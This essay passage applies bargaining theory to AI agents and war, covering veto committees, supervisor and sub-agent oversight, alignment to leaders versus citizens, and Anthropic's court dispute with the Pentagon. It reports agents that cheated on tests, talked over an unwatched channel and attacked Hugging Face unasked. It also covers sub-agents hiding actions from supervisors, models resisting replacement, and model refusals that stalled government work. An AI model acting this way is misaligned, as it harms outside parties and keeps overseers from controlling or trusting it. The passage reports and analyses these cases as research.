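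Developers who add safeguards to an AI negotiator should check which actions each safeguard can block. Requiring a monitor's approval for any use of force makes war less likely, but requiring it for any concession, as a cautious government might also want, makes a settlement harder to reach. Giving each specialist agent control of its own subject is also risky. Putnam warns that if each department sets the negotiating position on the issue it cares about most, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. In talks on the law of the sea, for example, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Someone needs the authority to give up a little on one issue to get more on the other.

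### Can a committee with vetoes act as one agent?

Bargaining theory usually gives each side a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the side prefers. The AI researcher John Wentworth once argued that a committee whose members all have vetoes can act coherently without a utility function, meaning that nobody can exploit it by charging it for a series of swaps that leaves it where it began. He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain both the original argument and their objection to it.

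In one example, two friends share a pizza and will exchange it only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They would exchange mushroom for pepperoni, but John would veto any exchange that gave them anchovy, and David would veto any that took it away.

No utility function fits these choices. If a refusal to exchange meant that two pizzas were equally good, anchovy would be as good as mushroom and also as good as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be equally good, but both friends prefer pepperoni. Still, no series of exchanges can bring the pair back to a pizza they gave up, since they accept an exchange only if it makes both of them better off.

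Wentworth and Lorell object that the pair misses opportunities. Suppose offers arrive at random. The friends could sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, but John vetoes the first step and David the second. They could agree in advance that John will give up his veto with some probability, and David his with another. With the right probabilities, they would get anchovy exactly as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both would be better off, and once the vetoes are gone, their joint choices follow a single ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents with vetoes have an incentive to make such contracts until the group acts like a single agent with one utility function.

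This argument is an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof. The subagents may expect different future offers, so that no pair of probabilities appeals to both, or they may fail to agree on how to share the gains. They also need a way to make the contract binding, because John has every reason to use his veto again when an anchovy pizza arrives.

### Dealing with the whole group

If the parts keep their vetoes, an outsider has to satisfy all of them, and the order of offers can change the result. Suppose the friends start with a plain cheese pizza, which both like least. If someone offers to swap it for mushroom and then offers pepperoni, they accept each swap and end up with pepperoni. If someone offers anchovy first, they accept it, and David then refuses pepperoni. An interim agreement with a committee could likewise rule out a final settlement that the committee would have accepted at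 the start. But the vetoes also help the outsider by making a signed treaty hard for the committee to abandon, because any part that benefits from the treaty can veto leaving it.

If the parts merge, the usual theory of bargaining between two actors applies again. The outsider only needs to offer the group as much as war is worth to it as a whole. But a merged group can break a treaty more easily, since no part can stop it when doing so becomes worthwhile for the whole.

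A rival gives the parts a reason not to merge, because it can adjust its offers to what the committee's members will veto, whereas the friends' offers arrive at random. Suppose A consists of two parts that value war at 0.4 and 0.55, and B is a unitary actor that makes the only offer. If A's parts merge and count equally, war is worth 0.475 to A, so B offers 0.475. If they keep their vetoes, B has to offer 0.55 to avoid war, and both parts prefer that to 0.475.

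If B also has two such parts and both sides keep their vetoes, they demand a total of 1.10 and fight. If both sides merge their parts, they demand 0.95 and can settle. If only one merges, the demands still total 1.025, so neither side can prevent the war by merging alone. A committee that expects to bargain with a rival has a reason to stay divided, though Wentworth and Lorell may be right that subagents gain by merging when the world does not react to them.

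### Supervisors that cannot see what their agents do

Many AI systems have a less equal structure, in which a supervising agent splits a task into parts, assigns them to sub-agents and combines the results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the supervisor faces the same problem as an employer who cannot watch his staff. Each sub-agent has read material that the supervisor has not, since a language model can take in only a limited amount of text. The supervisor may not see a sub-agent's reasoning, and nobody can easily tell what a model will do from the billions of numbers inside it.

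Economists distinguish two risks in this situation. An agent may misrepresent itself before the principal chooses it, which they call *adverse selection*. Once chosen, it may do things the principal cannot see, which is a wider form of the moral hazard that insurance creates. Neither risk does much harm if the sub-agents share the supervisor's goals. Rauba and colleagues doubt that they always do, and cite tests in which models facing replacement pursued their own goals.

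An outside party that negotiates with the supervisor therefore faces a new form of what Putnam called involuntary defection. The supervisor may sincerely promise that the system will leave a rival's network alone, while a sub-agent enters the network and reports only that it has finished its task. The rival would see a broken promise and might reasonably conclude that the supervisor had lied.

Economists often recommend paying agents for results when the principal cannot observe their effort. In Rauba and colleagues' example, an employer hires a gold miner. Working hard lowers the miner's utility by 10 and raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one third to two thirds. They calculate that a $100 bonus for a large find would get him to work hard, but this is wrong. The miner's utility from money is its square root, so $100 is worth 10 to him, and hard work adds only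 a one-third chance of getting it. The bonus would have to be $900. The employer would then expect to make $900, less than the $1,000 he would expect from paying nothing and letting the miner be lazy.

The corrected example is a better guide than the original. A supervisor may do best to tolerate some misconduct by its sub-agents because preventing it would cost too much, even if outsiders suffer from it. It is also unclear what would serve as a bonus for a language model that has no use for money.

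### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents with no appointed supervisor attacked a company, though none of their principals had told them to. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research after they spent six days at OpenAI.

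OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some of the agents discovered they could leave each other messages, often while looking for a way to cheat on tasks that turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Almost all were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

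The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test would be scored. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would read a record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the attack was based on a false belief. METR concludes that the agents could have got perfect scores by just submitting the answers.

Nobody was in overall command. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and many recipients passed work on to others, but different agents took the lead in the attack. The group also developed rules that let an agent claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file was missing and its owner had stopped responding. Another agent that wanted to replace the file announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked that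 agent.

These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a request to hold off. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another, setting off an action that nobody intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

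The agents' interests also diverged, even though most were copies of the same model. Some ran experiments that could help the group but would probably make them fail their own tasks. Others recruited volunteers by pressing agents that had little time left. One agent prepared such an experiment but cancelled it minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its score too high. At least one other concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was malicious and took no part.

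METR warns that it had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. There is also no comparison case without vetoes, so the incident cannot establish whether the vetoes restrained anyone. An experiment could test this by giving identical groups of agents the same dispute with a rival and varying only the rule for deciding whether to attack. In some groups any agent could attack alone, in others a majority would have to approve, and in the rest every agent would have a veto.

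### Was there anyone to make an agreement with?

If Hugging Face had noticed the attack at its height on 11 July and posted an offer on the message board, it would in some respects have been addressing a single actor. The agents shared an aim, divided up the work and followed one another's lead. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

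But no agent could have accepted the offer for the others. The coordinators had influence because other agents found their assignments useful, and they could not punish an agent that ignored a truce. They also would not have been there to keep a promise, because early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and all eleven agents identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Agents that remained, or found the board later, would have had no obligation to honour the coordinators' agreement.

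The group also had the most dangerous combination of rules. Any agent could start an attack without the others' consent, but the attack would end only if all of them stopped. If each of 700 agents independently had a 99 per cent chance of respecting a truce, the chance that all of them would is less than one in 1,000. But copies of the same model are not independent. An argument that persuaded one might persuade nearly all of them, which could make a truce far easier to reach than with 700 people. The truce would also be fragile, because an argument for breaking it could spread just as fast.

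OpenAI was a more suitable party to an agreement. The agents could make a promise but not enforce it, and OpenAI could have held them to it because it had launched them and could shut them down. To do that, it would have needed to know what they were doing, which is difficult when supposedly isolated agents communicate through a channel nobody is watching.

There was also probably nothing to bargain over. Hugging Face could not have settled with the agents by giving them some of its data, because they were searching that data for details of a check that did not exist. OpenAI could have told the agents that there was no check, but they might not have believed it, since a company trying to catch cheats would have had reason to say the same.

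## Whether AI that does what its principal wants removes these causes

OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principal wants, so agents with intent alignment would have left the platform alone. This suggests an optimistic argument that governments would avoid the wars that agency problems cause if they replaced their human agents with aligned AI, because the AI would try to do what the government wanted.

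The argument that such an AI removes these causes uses "principal" for two different parties. When a leader starts a war for private gain, the citizens are the principals and she is their agent. But a military AI would take its orders from her or her officers, so she would be the principal. An AI that does exactly what she wants would solve the principal-agent problem between her and her machines, but not the one between her and the citizens.

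The argument works best for wars started by people below the leader. Korinek and Balwit point out in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) that economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for rewards and penalties that make him serve the principal, whereas AI developers try to choose the agent's goals. An AI commander that wanted only what its government wanted would not launch an attack that the evidence didn't support in order to save itself, as a frightened general may.

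### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, even if that harms other people. It has *social alignment* if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. A system can have the first without the second. In one of their examples, a developer builds a system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it increases political polarisation, and leaves it unchanged.

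Intent alignment is closer to direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit note that under a common definition, an AI can be aligned with an operator who wants something that greatly harms others. A biased leader's war is an example. The leader who holds a tenth of her country's wealth of 100 and would receive a fifth of the spoils expects to gain 1 overall from the war, while the rest of her country expects to lose 11. A directly aligned AI would help her fight it.

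The effect on each cause of war therefore depends on whom the AI serves.

| Cause of war | If the AI serves the leader | If the AI serves the citizens |
|---|---|---|
| The leader would profit from war | Remains | Removed, if the AI can refuse to fight |
| The leader fights on to keep her office | Remains | Removed, if the AI can refuse to fight |
| A commander fights on to save his career | Removed, if AI replaces him | Removed, if AI replaces him |
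| An adviser slants his reports to the leader | Removed, but honest errors remain | Returns if she and the citizens want different things |
| Citizens choose a hawk to get better terms | Remains | Weaker, since the AI drops a demand when they do |

The fourth row shows why making AI serve the public may not fix the problem. If a leader is more eager for war than her citizens, an AI adviser that shares the citizens' goals will want her to demand less than she would like. Knowing this, she will discount its warnings as she would a dovish official's. Social alignment here replaces one agency problem with another, between the leader and her adviser.

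An AI that serves a country's citizens can also do great harm to foreigners. Korinek and Balwit apply social alignment separately to groups, countries and the world, and warn that countries compete, especially militarily. In the earlier example of a poor country with a rich neighbour, if no treaty could be enforced, an AI that faithfully served the poor country's citizens might attack, even though war would leave the two countries worse off overall.

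An AI aligned with the whole world would reject that war, but people would first have to agree on what they want from it. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method can combine people's preferences into one consistent ranking, short of letting one person decide everything. They therefore ask only that an AI respect the rankings on which people broadly agree. Nearly everyone would rank a negotiated border above a nuclear war, but the AI could not determine from that preference where the border should run.

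### Subordinates as brakes and accelerators

An obedient AI would replace officers and officials who don't always obey. These people can restrain a leader by refusing an order, delaying it until the crisis has passed or leaking it to a newspaper. They can also provoke a fight that the leader did not want.

Suppose a government's overall bias is its leader's bias multiplied by that of her subordinates, and it goes to war if the result exceeds 1.5, the threshold in the example with equal wealth. This crude rule is invented for illustration and isn't part of Jackson and Morelli's model. If the leader's bias is 2 and her subordinates' is 0.7, the result is 1.4 and the government stays at peace. Obedient AI adds no bias of its own, so it counts as 1, and replacing the subordinates with it raises the result to 2, which leads to war. But if the leader's bias is 1.2 and her subordinates' is 1.5,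 the result is 1.8 and the government goes to war. Replacing those subordinates with obedient AI lowers the result to 1.2, which prevents the war.

By the same rule, subordinates with a bias of 0.7 restrain only leaders whose bias is between 1.5 and about 2.1. Subordinates with a bias of 1.5 draw leaders whose bias is between 1 and 1.5 into war. Replacing these subordinates with machines makes no difference for other leaders.

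Both effects have historical precedents. In June 1999, Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, before NATO forces arrived. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways. The British general Mike Jackson refused, telling Clark that he would not start a third world war for him, and senior commanders in London and Washington supported Jackson. In September 1931, by contrast, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a stretch of railway, blamed the Chinese and began to conquer the region. The cabinet in Tokyo tried to limit the fighting, but the army ignored it.

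The German navy in October 1918 is an example of both. While the government was seeking an armistice, the admirals planned a last major battle against the British fleet without properly informing the chancellor. Sailors on several battleships refused to sail, and the admirals gave up the plan. An automated fleet would have fought the battle if it obeyed the admirals, and would have stayed in port without any need for a mutiny if it obeyed the chancellor.

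It is hard to tell from such cases which effect is more common. A leader who expects her generals to refuse an order may never give it, so this kind of restraint leaves few records, whereas an unauthorised attack is easy to find in the archives. But people who disobeyed have reason to exaggerate the disaster they say they averted. Nobody knows whether blocking the runways at Pristina would have led to any shooting.

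AI could weaken some checks on war more than others. Leaks are an example, because a leak requires only one person. If 100 people know of a secret plan for war and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody will. If AI that doesn't leak does the work of 95 of them, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Citizens would lose most of this protection even if the leader needed as many supporters as before to stay in office.

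### How aligned AIs could still fight

War could still happen even if every leader wanted peace and every AI tried to do what its leader wanted. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni explain how in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2022. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities rather than skill at one narrow task. They call a conflict costly if all the AIs involved would have preferred some other outcome.

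Clifton's post on the causes of conflict starts with private information and commitment problems, as Fearon's taxonomy does. It also covers a prize that the sides can neither divide nor allocate by drawing lots. Its main addition is *miscoordination*. Fearon assumed that rational sides would find a peaceful equilibrium if there was one, but two AIs may each commit to a high demand because each expects the other to give way. Clifton also includes two cases he thinks unlikely. The AIs may settle on a bad equilibrium when a better one is available, or one may refuse to cooperate because it thinks the other might punish cooperation.

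This taxonomy treats each AI as a unitary actor that maximises its own expected utility, so it misses wars caused by agency problems. If an AI serves a president whose private benefit from war is large enough to close the bargaining range, no outcome is better than war for both AIs, so the war does not count as costly, however much the citizens lose. Clifton considers such cases unlikely, but his examples are an AI that wants only to harm its rival and an AI that would rather punish its rival forever than compromise, both of which are much more unusual than a president who expects glory or spoils from war.

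The series is mainly about *unendorsed conflict*, which is conflict an AI enters that its principal would have rejected on reflection when deploying the AI. The date of deployment matters because the AI may later change its principal's mind. If its briefings gradually convinced a president that a rival could never be trusted, she might approve a war she would have ruled out a year earlier. The introduction to the series defines the term more narrowly, as conflict resulting from decisions that none of the AIs' principals would endorse, which excludes a war that one president wanted and the other did not. The introduction also sets aside leaders who order a clearly unjustified war, because changes to AI systems would not correct their motives.

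According to the post *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?*, aligned AIs enter a conflict their principals do not endorse only if two things go wrong. First, an AI lacks some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstands what its principal wants in a conflict. Second, consulting the principal fails to prevent the mistake.

An AI that learns what people want from their past decisions could misread their errors as preferences. Negotiators often wrongly assume that anything the other side gains is a loss to them, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. A president who made this error might have turned down deals that were good for both countries. Clifton warns that an AI studying her decisions could mistake the error for spite. It would then bargain as if she wanted to hurt the rival, when she would have preferred it to correct her mistake.

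An aligned AI should check with its principal before doing anything irreversible. But the fighting may have cut off their communication, she may have based her own view on the AI's mistaken advice, or she may have too little time to check. If an AI misjudges one crisis in ten and its principal catches nine of every ten mistakes, one crisis in 100 goes wrong. If she has time to catch only half, one in 20 does. In practice, the AI's mistakes and the principal's failures to catch them would probably occur together, since a fast and unfamiliar crisis is hard for both to judge.

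### Help from aligned assistants

One reply is that aligned AI could help solve these problems by speeding up research on bargaining, designing treaties that both sides can verify, and warning a president that her demand is incompatible with a commitment her rival has already made. Clifton and colleagues largely accept this, and recommend postponing questions that can wait until such assistants exist.

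But the help may come too late. Clifton points out that AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors that a rival could inspect. Even if they could design such successors, a government might fear falling behind while its AI designed them. Some systems may also be so complex that nobody can verify how willing they are to fight. If an early AI commits its government to a reckless demand, better assistants may be unable to undo the commitment. Partial progress could make matters worse, because governments that can make credible commitments may issue more threats and carry out more of them. Clifton therefore suggests writing a manual that tells the overseers of aligned AI which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

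None of this would help citizens whose leader wants the war. An assistant that shared her aims would help her plan it and win support for it.

Developers may also be able to make AI less warlike without achieving intent alignment. Clifton and colleagues argue that if competition in training can give systems a preference for harming rivals, developers can prevent this by not rewarding the systems competitively, even if they cannot predict what else the systems will want. They would have to do this early, before a system learns to behave well merely because it is in training.

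### AI that obeys the law or several principals

If an AI should not unconditionally obey either the leader or the citizens, it could also follow rules that its operator cannot change. Korinek and Balwit argue that society should impose some norms directly on AI systems, so that the systems follow them even when the operator does not. They add that such norms can be easier to enforce on machines. For example, it is easier to establish whether a lending algorithm is biased than it was with individual loan officers.

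*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents working for governments should be loyal to their principals but refuse to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. This would preserve one check that people now provide, since soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. But it would not prevent a lawful war that benefits the leader at her citizens' expense.

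The hard part is deciding who interprets the law. In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011, the Obama administration continued its operations over Libya past that limit, arguing that they were not "hostilities". An AI that accepted this interpretation would have carried on, while one that rejected it would have ended a military operation against the wishes of an elected president. American courts have usually avoided ruling on such disputes. An AI could limit its refusals to orders that are illegal on almost any interpretation, but leaders who go to war can usually find a lawyer to argue that the war is legal.

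A law-following AI might do more to prevent war by keeping treaties. If a rival could verify that a country's military AI would refuse to break an agreement, the rival would have less reason to fear a violation. That would ease a commitment problem between the two states, even if it left each leader's private interests unchanged.

Another proposal is to align AI with society as a whole. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs serving different people will come into conflict. It argues that no AI can settle these conflicts, because the people affected would not all accept its decision, and that only democratic procedures could win their consent. This is convincing within a country that has elections and courts, but two countries on the verge of war have no common electorate, so the proposal is least useful for wars between states.

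A government could instead require several people to approve any use of force by AI. If a president with a bias of 2 needs the consent of a legislature whose median member has a bias of 1.2, the legislature refuses, because that member would want war only with a bias above 1.5. The requirement should cover starting a war but not settling one, and it helps only if the legislators do not share the president's bias.

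### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American officials and an AI company have already gone to court over who may limit the military use of AI. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic, the company he leads, was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, "for any lawful purpose". Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforced its limits through its contracts and safeguards in the model.

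Talks collapsed in February 2026. President Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about the use of AI. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying these actions as "slim".

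An appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court therefore did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The court thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

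Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling, noting that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The courts also disagreed about the motive. The appeals court held that the government acted because contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic said in public. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

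The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two uses Anthropic names.

In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and a year later more than 100 of its employees asked for limits like Anthropic's. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also restrict the use of its technology in autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon does accept some written limits.

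### Who should set the limits?

The case for democratic command is that voters elect the president and can remove one who uses AI badly, but have no such power over a chief executive who withholds it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. A company that can stop a war may also be able to push its government towards one, and the history of company-states gives little reason to trust companies' judgement about the use of force. Amodei accepts in his statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

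Refusals, even well-meant ones, also create a practical problem for an officer, whose system may stop working for reasons she cannot predict. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Amodei argues for limits because he thinks today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the appeals judges' own worry about unpredictable behaviour supports him. People normally expect a company to say so when it knows its product is unsafe for some purpose. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports on a court filing in which 17 former officials warn that developers will stop adding safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. Limits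 also matter because requiring uses to be "lawful" is a weak restraint when the government interprets the law.

Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance did not give it a veto over war. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. But the limit on autonomous weapons does bear on the causes of war, because it keeps people in positions where they can refuse an order. The limit on surveillance protects people who might leak a plan or organise against it.

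The strongest objection to a supplier's control applies to unforeseen refusals. If a contract bars a system from selecting and attacking targets on its own, commanders can plan around the restriction or buy a different system, but they cannot plan around a model that stops mid-operation because it has misread a request. Companies therefore have a better claim to decide in advance what they will sell than to judge each operation as it happens.

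A company's contract terms are a poor substitute for legislation, because a government that dislikes them can look for another supplier. If a legislature banned a use of AI, the ban would bind every supplier and the president too, and voters could hold the legislators who wrote it to account. The law would have to be specific, because one that merely required "appropriate" human control would leave the president's own officials to decide what that meant.
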